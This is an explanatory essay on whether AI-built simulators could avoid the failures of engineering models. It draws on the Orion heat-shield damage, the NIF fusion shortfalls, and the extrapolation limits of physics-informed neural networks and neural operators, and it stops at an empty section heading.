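# Would simulators built by AI escape the failures of engineering models, or would physical tests still be needed?

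## What is a simulator, and what would it mean for an AI to build one?

A simulator is a computer program that predicts how a physical system will behave, such as how air flows over a wing or how a car body folds in a crash. Engineers use simulators because building and breaking the real thing is slow and expensive, and because some events are impossible to stage. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) gives as examples the failure of a full-scale containment building at a nuclear power plant and a transport accident involving a nuclear weapon.

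Engineers have also trusted simulators that turned out to be wrong, including those for the heat shield of NASA's Orion spacecraft and for fusion experiments. AI systems now write simulation code, and in some fields neural networks make the predictions instead. Would simulators built by AI, perhaps by an AI far more capable than any human engineer, avoid such errors, or would someone still have to build and test the real thing? The answer depends largely on which part of the simulator is wrong.

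### The parts of a simulator

Take a small problem that Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, use as an illustration: a substance spreads through a rectangular region with a round hole in it. The governing equation states the physics. In one dimension it reads

∂c/∂t = ∂/∂x (D ∂c/∂x) + s

where c is the concentration, D is the diffusivity (how readily the substance spreads through the material) and s is any source that adds or removes some of it. So the concentration at a point changes because the substance flows from crowded places to emptier ones, and because a source supplies more. Most engineering simulators rest on equations of this family, which express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. An error enters here when somebody leaves out a term. Without s, the program computes a perfectly good answer for a region that has no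 source.

A computer cannot handle every point at every instant, so the programmer cuts space into cells and time into steps. This is discretization. If D is the same everywhere, the simplest rule for cell number i is

new cᵢ = cᵢ + Δt × [ D (cᵢ₋₁ − 2cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁) / Δx² + sᵢ ]

where Δx is the width of a cell and Δt the length of a step. The program applies the rule to every cell, then does it all again for the next step, often many thousands of times. Conventional code that works like this is a solver. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSolver*, describe it as a function that turns the state of the system at one step into the state at the next. Cells that are too wide blur sharp features. Steps that are too long do worse damage: with the rule above, once D Δt/Δx² passes one half, tiny errors can grow at every step until the numbers are nonsense.

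Some effects are too small to capture on any grid that computers can handle. The smallest swirls in the air around an airliner are well under a millimetre across, so the programmer uses an approximate formula for their average effect, known as a turbulence model. Similar formulas describe how a metal yields or how a joint slips. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, call these "embedded models" and describe a typical physics simulator as highly reliable theory with less reliable pieces set inside it. Conservation of energy is not in doubt, for example, but the turbulence formula goes wrong when a flow differs in kind from the flows it was fitted to.

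A simulator also needs material parameters, such as D or the stiffness of an alloy, which usually come from measurements on samples. The delivered part may differ from the sample, or the value may shift with temperature. Finally, the simulator needs initial conditions (the state at the start) and boundary conditions (what happens at the edges).

Song and colleagues made five versions of their example, each with a different error. They left out the source, used a uniform D when the real one varied by location, let the wall of the hole absorb the substance when nothing should have crossed it, started from the wrong concentrations, and computed a final steady state when the task required the change over time. All five were silent failures, meaning that they ran, converged without a warning and produced plausible pictures but were wrong.

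### Verification and validation

Engineers check a simulator in two ways. Verification means checking that the code solves its equations correctly. Validation means comparing the simulator's results with measurements to check that its equations and inputs match reality. Oberkampf and colleagues quote the engineer Patrick Roache, who describes verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics.

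Verification doesn't require a laboratory. An engineer can run the code on a problem with a known exact answer. She can also halve the cell width and quarter the time step, which should cut the error of the rule above to about a quarter. If it doesn't, something in the code is probably wrong. Oberkampf and colleagues name five main sources of coding and numerical errors: cells too coarse, time steps too long, an iterative calculation stopped too early, rounding, and programming mistakes.

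AI has not eliminated errors in numerical code. In 2026 a community of programmers held a competition for fast code to perform QR factorization, a standard operation that splits a matrix into two simpler ones. Some entrants reported building their code with AI agents. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the top five entries, all of which had passed every official test. The winner ran 107 times faster than the competition's baseline but failed on 155 of 1,050 new test cases from the organizers' own generator. Each of the other four also failed on some, while the baseline passed them all. The auditors needed only a computer to find these failures.

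Validation, unlike verification, requires comparison with the physical world. Verification has to come first, because several errors can cancel one another and make a bad simulator agree with experiment. Definitions of validation differ. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) includes a tolerance that depends on the model's intended use, while Oberkampf and colleagues want validation to measure the disagreement and leave others to decide whether it is small enough. Under either definition, a successful comparison supports a simulator's predictions only for particular quantities under particular conditions. Oliver and colleagues explicitly say that one cannot speak of a model's validity in general.

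Calibration means adjusting a model's free parameters until its output matches measurements. It is easy to mistake for validation, but because the parameters were chosen to produce that match, the match is weak evidence that the model will be accurate in any new situation.

### Three failures that survive correct code

A simulator's prediction can be wrong even if its code is flawless and its grid is as fine as anyone could want. In the engineering record, this happens mostly in three ways.

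One source of error is unmodeled physics, an effect that matters in reality but is missing from the simulator's equations or inputs. Using a finer grid won't reveal the effect, because it only makes the solution to the existing equations more accurate. Oberkampf and colleagues note that experiments on several interacting effects may reveal a phenomenon nobody expected or knew about, and that engineers may then have to revise the whole test plan.

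Another is extrapolation, the use of a model under conditions outside those in which engineers fitted or checked it. (Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution use.) Oberkampf and colleagues describe two regions of conditions, one where tests have confirmed the model and one where people need its predictions. In most engineering design, the tested region completely covers the needed one. The regions overlap only partly for the crash behaviour of a new car structure, or for a probe entering another planet's atmosphere. For many high-consequence systems, Oberkampf and colleagues think the regions don't overlap at all, because nobody can run experiments under closely related conditions.

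Oliver and colleagues point out that every prediction is an extrapolation of a sort, since nobody needs to predict what they have already measured. They hold that a prediction about a new situation can be reliable if it rests on reliable theory and each formula embedded in that theory is used only within the range where it has been tested. For example, predicting how a bridge of a new shape will behave can be a safe extrapolation if its steel bears only ordinary loads at ordinary temperatures, because steel has already been tested under those conditions.

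The remaining failure is the shared blind spot, an error shared by several models, or by a model and the test meant to check it, which makes their agreement misleading. Two simulators that take the same wrong number from the same table will agree, and so will a simulator and a test rig that both leave out the vibration the real machine will undergo. Comparing models with one another catches only the mistakes they don't share.

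### A pendulum beyond its range

The pendulum makes a good example of extrapolation because the right answer is available. For a weight on a rigid, massless rod of length L, Newton's laws give

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

where θ is the angle from the vertical and g the acceleration due to gravity. Textbooks replace sin θ with θ, which is nearly the same number when the angle is small, and the period (the time for one full swing back and forth) comes out as

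T₀ = 2π √(L/g)

The width of the swing does not appear in this formula at all. Without the shortcut, the period is

T = 4 √(L/g) ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin² φ), with φ running from 0 to π/2

where k is the sine of half the starting angle. This integral has no expression in elementary functions, so a computer has to evaluate it numerically. The figures from 22.5 degrees upwards follow from periods that Graber-Mitchell (2018), in *Finding the period of a simple pendulum*, calculated.

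| Starting angle | True period, compared with the small-angle formula |
|---|---|
| 10° | 0.2% longer |
| 22.5° | 1.0% longer |
| 45° | 4.0% longer |
| 67.5° | 9.4% longer |
| 90° | 18.0% longer |

An engineer who has only timed small swings might not notice the formula's error. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, put the typical error of a stopwatch measurement at 0.1%, and the formula's error stays below that up to about 7 degrees. At 10 degrees it is about twice the timing error, which a careful experimenter might catch but most people would blame on their own timing. So the formula passes validation, even though its error at 90 degrees is more than ninety times larger than at 10 degrees.

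Better clocks would help somewhat. For modest swings, the true period is close to T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16), where θ₀ is the starting angle in radians. Lima and Arun trace this correction to Bernoulli in 1749. Somebody with millisecond timing could detect the faint effect in small swings alone and extrapolate it to 90 degrees. They would predict a period 15.4% longer than T₀, while the true period is 18% longer.

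Large swings also involve physical effects that neither formula includes. When Lima and Arun built a pendulum, they found that nylon cords stretch considerably in wide swings and cause unwanted vibrations, and that air drag had skewed earlier experimenters' measurements above 35 degrees. They eventually used sewing thread and a lead weight.

### What "AI-built" can mean

People use the phrase "AI-built simulator" for quite different things.

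An AI-built simulator can be a learned one, in which a neural network fitted to data or to equations replaces the hand-written solver. There is solid evidence for this approach in at least one field, short-term weather prediction, which Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, counts among the few real successes of machine learning in scientific computing. He adds that this success rests on more than 50 years of work on conventional simulators and on methods for feeding sensor data into them. A learned simulator still depends on everything that a solver's parts represent, including material behaviour and small-scale effects. But these are mixed together in the network's fitted numbers, so an engineer cannot easily isolate one and check it.

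An AI-built simulator can also be a conventional solver written by AI agents, which are language models that plan a task, write code, run it and fix it with little supervision. Such a solver has the same parts as one written by people and can fail in all the same places. The evidence on this approach is mixed. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write a solver for the afterglow of the Big Bang. Within days, the solver's output agreed with that of an established code to better than one percent, but it was not acceptably accurate in every regime. The agent had a reference solution, meaning a trusted answer to check its work against.

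Agents do less well when they must choose the physical model themselves. Jiang and colleagues gave them 168 such tasks, with 30 minutes for each, and the best overall score was 48.7%. In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, Yang (2026) reports that automated checking cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5% across 134 test cases. But these checks are mostly verification, which tests whether the code solves the stated problem correctly, so a problem statement that omits a physical effect can pass.

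Finally, it can mean a simulator built by a hypothetical designer far beyond human ability. No such designer exists, so there is no evidence about what it could build. Arguments about such a simulator have to start from the limits that the laws of physics, the existing data and the available computing power place on what any designer could work out.

### What was the failed prediction missing?

In all of these cases, when a prediction fails, it helps to ask what kind of knowledge was missing. The missing knowledge was inferable if existing data, or laws drawn from those data, already implied it, computable if more computation would have produced it, and measurable-only if only a new measurement would have provided it.

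The pendulum gives an example of each. The correct equation was inferable because it follows from Newton's laws. The period at 90 degrees was then computable by evaluating the integral. The amount that a particular nylon cord stretches is measurable-only for someone with no data on the material, because they can't work it out by thinking about pendulums.

How much greater intelligence helps depends on which kind of knowledge is needed, because intelligence draws conclusions from existing information. A more intelligent designer could catch every inferable mistake before anything is built. When the knowledge is computable, the gain is large but limited, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed but not always enough to make it feasible. When the knowledge is measurable-only, a more intelligent designer can choose a more informative experiment and learn more from the result, but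 someone still has to run the experiment.

The sorting is not always clear. After a failure, somebody often finds an old paper that seems to have predicted it, so it is fairer to judge by what a designer could have worked out beforehand, without knowing where to look. The boundary can also change, because a property that engineers must measure now may later become computable.

Some forecasts of rapid AI-driven progress assume that AI could do most engineering inside a computer, at a computer's speed. But if much of the missing knowledge can only be obtained by measurement, new hardware will arrive no faster than people and machines can test it. Duraisamy expects roughly this, though he grants that self-improving AI might get around physical bottlenecks in ways nobody has yet imagined.

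## How have trusted simulations gone wrong, and what revealed the error?

Two well-documented cases are the heat shield of NASA's Orion spacecraft and the fusion experiments at the National Ignition Facility in California. In both, a capable team spent years on its models, the real system behaved differently, and investigators then worked out why. Because successful predictions don't prompt such investigations, these cases can't be used to estimate how often simulations fail.

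Some predictions for Orion itself were very accurate. When the capsule returned from the Moon in April 2026, it reached the atmosphere at almost 40,000 km/h, within one mile per hour of the predicted speed (NASA, 2026). That prediction rests mostly on gravity, which physicists understand very well, whereas the behaviour of a burning heat shield is much harder to predict.

### A heat shield with a thousand tests behind it

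Orion carries astronauts home from the Moon in NASA's Artemis programme. Its heat shield is about five metres across and reaches temperatures of up to 2,760°C. The outer layer consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, which *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) describes as an epoxy resin with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. Avcoat protects the capsule by ablation, a process in which heat breaks down the resin, releasing gas and leaving a crust of char. The gas carries heat away as it escapes through the char, which gradually wears off.

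The Apollo capsules and an Orion capsule flown on a 2014 test also had Avcoat shields, but workers made those by filling a honeycomb with Avcoat by hand, one cell at a time. Orion's had 320,000 cells, according to NASA's *Testing* (2026). After the 2014 flight, NASA switched to moulded blocks without a honeycomb, which were lighter and quicker to make. But AmericaSpace's *Artemis II Orion Heatshield Update* (2024) reports that the honeycomb had kept any crack from spreading beyond a single cell. The good record of the older shields was therefore weaker evidence about the new one than it might have seemed.

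The new shield also had to survive a longer route. In a skip entry, the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere, uses its lift to rise out again, and then makes its final descent. This lets Orion land near San Diego no matter when it leaves the Moon.

*Orion Aerosciences and Thermal Protection System Overview* (Vander Kam and Amar, 2021) explains how NASA predicted the heat shield's behaviour. A code called CHAR solved equations for how heat and gas moved through Avcoat, the shield's material, as it broke down. The engineers gave the code measured properties of Avcoat and "anchored" it to the results of arc-jet tests, in which a stream of extremely hot gas flows over a sample. They compared the model with the tests on how far the surface had worn back and on the temperature at various depths. A sample can match the model on both measures and still be close to cracking. The calculations that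 set the shield's thickness were also one-dimensional, following heat only straight inwards from the surface.

By July 2021 the team had run more than 1,420 arc-jet tests at NASA's Ames Research Center and about 200 elsewhere. In 2022, while the first capsule was on its way around the Moon, NASA published *After 15 Years, 1,000 Tests, Orion's Heat Shield Ready*. In it, Jeremy Vander Kam, the deputy manager of the heat-protection system, said that "everything points to a thermal protection system that's going to work great". He knew that ground tests had limits. One of the slides that he and Amar had presented the year before was titled "Arc Jet Testing is No Substitute for Flying!", and another listed "not all physics" among the drawbacks of ground tests.

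### How trapped gas broke the shield

The capsule returned from this uncrewed flight, Artemis I, on 11 December 2022. Charred material had broken off its heat shield in 103 places, and some of the holes were more than an inch deep (*It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well*, 2026). A crew would have survived. The structure under the Avcoat reached only 160°F (71°C), against a limit of 500°F (260°C) (Berger, *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?*, 2026). But NASA had not expected the damage. Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, said that the char had come away "differently than what our computer models and what our ground testing predicted" (Tingley, *NASA's Artemis 1 Orion spacecraft aced moon mission despite heat shield issue*, 2023).

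NASA did not publish the cause until December 2024. During the first dip into the atmosphere, the surface of the shield heated up and began to char. When the capsule then rose, the surface heating fell and char formed more slowly, but heat that had built up inside the blocks kept turning the resin below the surface into gas. Gas can pass through well-formed char, but most of the original Avcoat was nearly impermeable, so the blocks produced gas faster than they could release it. Pressure built up until the Avcoat cracked in planes parallel to the outer surface and pieces of char broke off.

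A standard formula for slow flow through porous material, Darcy's law, gives a rough idea of how much depends on permeability. To push gas through a layer, the pressure on one side must exceed the pressure on the other by about

Δp = μqL / k

where μ is the viscosity of the gas, q is the volume of gas that crosses each square metre per second, L is the thickness of the layer and k is its permeability. If k is a hundred times smaller, the same flow of gas needs a hundred times the pressure. Long before that, the layer may crack.

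Before the flight, NASA had tried to reproduce the skip on the ground, but at much higher heating rates than the capsule met. At those rates, permeable char formed as expected and let the gas out. The gentler heating of the real flight still produced gas but formed char more slowly, so trapped gas cracked the Avcoat. The ground test was misleading because its extra heat prevented this cracking. Engineers often assume that a harsher test is safer, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, but that assumption was wrong for Avcoat.

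The engineers had adjusted the model to agree with the tests, so it missed what the tests missed and couldn't be used to correct them. More arc-jet tests at the same high heating rates would have increased confidence in the prediction without making it more accurate.

Amit Kshatriya, who led NASA's Moon to Mars programme, blamed "a lot of little links in the error chain". The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) reports that he said these links included changes to the Avcoat recipe and the shape of the pieces, and the gradual loss since Apollo of knowledge about how to make the material.

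### Finding the cause and flying again

Engineers cut about 200 samples from the damaged shield. The Avcoat had not cracked or lost char in the small part of the shield that had been more permeable than the rest, which Kshatriya called "the key clue for us."

The team then ran 121 tests in eight campaigns. Unlike the engineers before the flight, they had a record of the conditions inside a real shield, because sensors at several depths had measured temperature, pressure and strain on the way down. Using these data and an improved arc jet at Ames, the team reproduced the flight's heating on the ground, and the Avcoat cracked there too. One test block had a permeable upper part and an impermeable lower part, so the team could expose both to the same heating. An independent review panel agreed with NASA about the cause.

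The shield for the next flight, Artemis II, had the same weakness, but NASA decided to keep the shield and change the route. The new route dropped the skip and limited the distance from the edge of the atmosphere to splashdown to 1,775 nautical miles (3,287 km). Orion was designed for up to 4,800 nautical miles. Berger reports that the heating time fell from 14 minutes to 8, while Marín reports a fall from 20 to 13, perhaps because they count from different points. Spending less time at moderate heat gave gas less time to build up.

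Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat protection for the space shuttle, told Berger that he would never be happy with a workaround on "the worst version of that heat shield we could possibly fly". NASA's engineers had done what they informally called "what if we're wrong" testing, in case their analysis was mistaken. They exposed the structure beneath the Avcoat to intense heat for up to ten minutes and concluded that the capsule would hold even if large pieces of the shield came off.

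Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and splashed down on 10 April 2026. First inspections found far less char loss than on Artemis I in 2022, and NASA judged the result consistent with the arc-jet tests it had run after that flight. In October, NASA (2026) published a review confirming that the shield had performed as expected. NASA found char loss in nine places, against 103 on Artemis I, and both cracking and char loss were a tenth of the earlier level, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). Engineers had begun taking samples and X-ray scans of the shield's interior in August. When NASA published the review, they were still testing the material and comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to measure how much had worn away.

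This is better evidence for NASA's explanation than the inquiry alone could give. The engineers predicted that a shorter flight would greatly reduce the damage, and it did. But the flight avoided the skip, so it showed that they could limit the damage without testing whether they could predict how a shield would behave in the conditions that had caused it. NASA plans to use more permeable Avcoat from Artemis III onwards, partly to restore the longer range. A long skip on the way home from the Moon would be a tougher test of how well the engineers now understand the material.

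### What could anyone have known before Artemis I?

Engineers could have inferred much of this beforehand. The relation between trapped gas and pressure has long been known. They had found the permeable patches before launch, so they knew that permeability varied across the shield. They also knew roughly how the heating would rise and fall, because Vander Kam and Amar's slides plot it over time for several routes. Someone who combined these facts could have asked where the gas would go during the lull.

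There may even have been a direct warning. Berger reports that a 2019 test hinted at the char loss later seen in flight, although NASA officials said the finding was ambiguous and had not caused alarm at the time. *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, a critic's account of a January 2026 meeting with NASA, is harsher. When the critic mentioned char flaking off during an arc-jet test, Kshatriya answered that hindsight is 20/20. The critic disagreed, arguing that the programme's engineers had looked for confirmation when they should have studied the outliers, and that its raw data probably contained several earlier cases of cracking. The critic had not been able to examine those data, so the claim about earlier cracking is only a guess, though a plausible one. AI could do well at searching thousands of old test records for such oddities.

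A designer who suspected a problem would next have needed a model that combines heat, gas flow and fracture to compute whether the pressure could crack a block. Researchers have since worked on such models. In *A Study of TPS Defects using a One-Domain Porous Media Model* (2025), van Gogh, Battiato and colleagues write that the mechanical wear of heat shields became a priority because of the damage on Artemis I. No law of physics prevented anyone from writing such a code ten years earlier.

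But the code would have needed values for the permeability and strength of half-charred Avcoat. These depend on how the factory mixed and moulded the particular batch, and in practice they could only be found by measurement. NASA had three laboratories run permeability tests after the flight.

In October 2026 researchers were still learning what happens inside such materials. *X-Rays and AI Reveal How Spacecraft Heat Shields Burn in Real Time* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes an experiment at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that took three-dimensional X-ray images of heat-shield materials as they broke down. Ground cork in one material vaporized quickly and left hollow spaces. Another material, based on silicone, developed branching channels through which gas could escape. The test chamber reached 900°C but apparently couldn't reproduce the rush of air past a real shield. The researchers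 also hadn't yet added their findings to the simulations engineers use.

So a more capable designer could plausibly have foreseen the danger to Orion. But the sensible next step would have been to measure the permeability of the blocks and run an arc-jet test at lower heat, rather than trust a calculation with uncertain inputs. That might have required upgrading the arc jet, since the improvements that allowed an accurate reproduction came only after the flight. Even so, it would have cost far less than discovering the problem on a flight around the Moon.

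### The fusion shots that fell short

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses 192 laser beams to compress hydrogen until it fuses. The beams fire into a small metal cylinder called a hohlraum, whose walls then give off X-rays. The X-rays heat a capsule about two millimetres wide inside the cylinder. The capsule's outer layer, the ablator, blasts outwards and drives the rest inwards, squeezing the hydrogen until a hot spot forms at the centre and nuclei begin to fuse. The goal was ignition, which the laboratory came to define as releasing more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered.

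Livermore's codes predicted that the National Ignition Facility (NIF) would achieve ignition by 2012, but the National Ignition Campaign ended that September without achieving it. Osolin (2015) reports in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* that when the laboratory's researchers compared their main code, HYDRA, with the shots, detailed simulations overpredicted the yield by factors of three to ten across the whole campaign. The simulations were run after the shots, so wrong guesses about the experimental conditions could not explain the gap. The most detailed three-dimensional simulations also overpredicted the yield.

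Small errors in a simulation can cause large errors in the predicted fusion yield, because at the temperatures these shots reached, the rate of fusion rises roughly with the fourth power of temperature. If the hot spot is 20% cooler than predicted and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 0.8⁴, or about 41% of the prediction. A slightly lopsided implosion, or a little cold material in the wrong place, can therefore reduce the yield to well below the forecast.

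The researchers looked again at a shot from 21 March 2012, which had compressed its fuel more than any earlier shot.

| Simulation of the March 2012 shot | Simulated yield divided by measured yield |
|---|---|
| One-dimensional, new series | 125 |
| Two-dimensional, best published earlier | 15 |
| Three-dimensional, new series | 1.5 |

A one-dimensional simulation treats the capsule as a perfect sphere, in which conditions vary only with distance from the centre. Two dimensions allow distortions that are symmetrical about an axis, and three allow any shape. Finer computation surely accounts for some of the improvement in the table, since a perfect sphere can't be lopsided. But the table doesn't show that it accounts for all of it, because the earlier three-dimensional runs had also been far too optimistic, and the new one included effects that they had left out.

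Experiments after the campaign identified three effects that were larger than expected. The X-rays pressed unevenly on the capsule, which distorted the core. The tent, a thin plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, disturbed the implosion. In some shots, ablator also mixed into the hot spot.

Osolin describes the effects as larger than anticipated, which suggests that the designers knew about them but misjudged their size. They must have known about the tent, because they had put it there. Every simulation leaves out thousands of details that its developers think are harmless, and they are usually right.

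Much of the missing knowledge could have been computed. The tent's thickness and position were known, and its effect on the implosion follows from ordinary physics. But the tent is a membrane roughly a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, so simulating its effect requires very small cells and a lot of computing time. Uneven X-rays were harder to simulate because they depend on how the laser light interacts with hot gas inside the hohlraum, which the codes did not predict reliably. A designer with vastly more computing power could have included every suspected cause from the beginning. The researchers at Livermore had to choose which details to simulate, and they used the experiments to decide.

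The figure of 1.5 also needs some caution, because the researchers already knew the result of the shot and had learned from later experiments what to add to their model. The agreement is therefore closer to calibration than to a successful prediction, although what they added was real physics. The agreement, which they themselves called imperfect, was good evidence that they had found the largest errors in their model of that shot, but much weaker evidence that they could predict the yield of a new design.

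### The shot that worked

NIF reached ignition on 5 December 2022, ten years late, after the laboratory had fired many more shots and changed its designs in response. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15.

This time a forecast favoured success. A team at Livermore had trained a neural network on many simulations and corrected it with results from earlier shots. It gave a probability of ignition rather than a single predicted yield. Reported values range from about 50% in some accounts to 74% in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025), by Spears and colleagues. One successful shot can hardly settle which estimate was better, because success was only about one and a half times as likely with a 74% chance as with a 50% chance. A forecaster would need a long series of shots to show that the probabilities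 were reliable.

The method still improved on the practice of 2012 because it accounted for the simulator's past errors. If a code has overestimated the yield of a dozen similar shots, a network can learn to lower the next estimate without identifying whether the tent or the X-rays caused the error. But the network learns this correction from those measured shots, so the correction may fail for a design that differs from them in an important way.

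## Do neural networks that learn physics work outside their training range?

The network that forecast ignition at Livermore corrected a conventional simulator. Other networks replace the solver, and most of these are either physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) or neural operators. Engineers train a PINN to satisfy a given equation, usually for one problem at a time. A neural operator learns from many solved examples to turn an input function, such as the starting temperature at every point of a plate, into the full solution.

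Both can be very accurate on problems like the ones they were trained on. Outside that range, some changes to the problem hardly affect the error, while others multiply it by ten or more. A network's accuracy inside the range is a poor predictor of how well it will do outside it.

### How a PINN learns from an equation

A PINN is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it. It takes a position x and a time t and returns a value u(x, t). Because it is a formula, a computer can calculate its slopes exactly and check them against an equation. A common test case is convection:

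∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

This describes a pattern that moves at speed β without changing shape, like a band of dye carried around a ring-shaped pipe. Training adjusts the numbers to make a single score, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = w₁E + w₂B + w₃I + w₄M

E is the mean square of the residual, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x, at points scattered over the pipe and the time interval. The residual is zero wherever the network's output satisfies the equation, so E can be computed without knowing the solution. B measures how badly the output breaks the boundary conditions, which for a ring require the output to match at the two ends. I measures the mismatch with the starting pattern. M measures the mismatch with any measurements, and engineers leave it out when they have none. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts.

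A small loss does not guarantee a good solution. Suppose the dye starts as the wave sin x, so that the true solution is sin(x − βt). Now take the wrong answer

u = (1 − t/T) sin(x − βt)

in which the wave travels at the right speed but fades away completely by time T. It fits the starting pattern and the boundary conditions perfectly, so B and I are zero. Its residual is −sin(x − βt)/T, which makes E equal to 1/(2T²). For T = 10 that is 0.005, and for T = 100 it is 0.00005. In both cases the wave has vanished by the end and the prediction there is 100% wrong. The equation constrains the rate of change, and a tiny error in a rate adds up if it lasts long enough.

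PINNs do fail on this equation in practice. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that the usual training worked on fairly trivial problems but easily broke down on slightly harder ones involving convection, reaction or diffusion. The networks were large enough to represent the right answer, but the training could not find it. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) checked this on a convection-diffusion problem. A small network fitted the correct solution when trained on it directly, but the same network failed when trained on the equation instead.

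The right solution is hard to find because most training points check only whether the output obeys the equation locally, which infinitely many functions do. A flat line, for example, satisfies the convection equation. Only the starting pattern identifies the right solution, and its influence has to spread from t = 0 through the whole interval during training.

### What better training fixed

Krishnapriyan and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first trains the network on an easy version of the equation, such as one with a low β, and gradually makes it harder. The second trains the network on one short time interval after another, using the end of each as the start of the next. Wang, Sankaran and Perdikaris (2022) later introduced "causal" training, which gives later times little weight until the network solves the equation accurately at earlier times.

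Such changes can greatly reduce error. In *Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs* (2024), an ordinary PINN had a relative error of 57% at β = 30. A version that takes the equation's coefficient as an extra input, and so learns a family of related problems, had an error of 9%. On a reaction equation, the error fell from 98% to under 2%.

The best counterexample to the early pessimism comes from pure mathematics. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Wang, Bennani and colleagues used PINNs to look for solutions of fluid equations that develop singularities, where gradients become infinitely steep in a finite time. They wanted unstable solutions, which an ordinary step-by-step simulation is likely to miss because the slightest disturbance to the starting state sends the fluid on a different course. They used coordinates that zoom in as the singularity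 approaches, which turns the blow-up into a fixed shape, and trained networks to find that shape with an optimizer that accounts for the curvature of the loss. For some solutions, the remaining error was close to the computer's rounding error.

So low accuracy is not an inherent weakness of PINNs. But the mathematicians had two advantages that an engineer who has left out a physical effect lacks. They knew their equations exactly, because they were studying the equations themselves, and they could place training points wherever they needed an answer.

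### Past the last trained moment

Suppose the training points run from t = 0 to t = 1. The loss has no term at t = 1.1, so training never penalizes a wrong answer there. Many smooth functions agree almost perfectly up to t = 1 and then diverge, and which one the network learns depends on its design and the path training took.

Fesser and Qiu (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, found that for some equations their PINNs did nearly as well outside the training interval as inside it. For others they did badly, and once a network was accurate inside the interval, making it larger or adding more training points there did not improve its accuracy outside. They found that extrapolation failed when the mix of frequencies in the solution changed over time, and not because of rapid oscillations, which many researchers had blamed. Transfer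 learning, which starts from a network already trained on related problems, reduced the extrapolation error by up to 82%.

A simpler option for an engineer who knows the equation is to add training points between t = 1 and t = 2 and retrain the network. This takes computing time but no new measurements, so the missing knowledge is computable in the sense used for the pendulum.

### How a neural operator works

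A PINN usually has to be retrained for each new starting state or boundary condition, which is tedious when comparing a thousand designs. A neural operator is meant to avoid this retraining. Its developers run a conventional solver on many cases, train the network on the inputs and solutions, and then use it on new inputs without further training.

The best-known design is the Fourier neural operator, or FNO. It first expands the input at each point into a longer list of numbers, v(x), and then passes this through several layers. Each layer computes

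new v(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹[ A · F(v) ](x) )

F is the Fourier transform, which rewrites v as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A multiplies the amplitudes of the lowest-frequency waves by learned weights and discards the other waves. F⁻¹ turns the result back into a function of position. Because every wave stretches across the whole region, these steps let each point influence every other. W v(x) treats each point separately and preserves some of the fine detail that A discards. σ then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. After the last layer, the network converts the list at each point into the predicted solution.

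A Fourier neural operator (FNO) applies its weights to frequencies rather than grid points, so it can run on a grid of any resolution, but its answer may not be accurate.

DeepONet, another common design, uses two networks. The "branch" takes the input function and outputs numbers b₁, b₂, …, and the "trunk" takes a location y and outputs numbers t₁, t₂, …. The prediction at y is the sum b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + …. A third design, the convolutional neural operator (CNO), applies small local filters at several scales.

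### How much the error grows

*Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (Shikhman, 2026) compared these three designs on five families of equations. Shikhman trained 50 networks for each combination of design and family, or 750 in total, and then changed one thing at a time: a physical coefficient, the boundary or end conditions, the grid, the number of time steps, or the amount of noise in the input. He divided each network's worst error under the change by its error on ordinary test cases, so a factor of 1 means no harm and a factor of 2 means the error doubled.

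| Equation and change | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (steady heat and similar), rescaled coefficients | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Poisson, different grid | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Poisson, slightly disturbed input | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger (waves), stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow), lower viscosity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Navier–Stokes, many more time steps | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
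| Black–Scholes (option prices), new kind of payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |

The FNO had the lowest ordinary error on all five families, yet on Poisson's equation it deteriorated most. The CNO had the highest ordinary error on that equation but hardly got worse. Anyone choosing between them on a standard test would have picked the FNO, with no warning that it would deteriorate.

These factors are relative, so a network with a large factor may still be more accurate than one that was inaccurate from the start. Shikhman's networks were also small, and larger ones might well do better. Those for Navier–Stokes learned from only 128 examples. The study is stronger evidence that robustness varies between equations than for any particular number in the table.

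### New materials, boundaries and shapes

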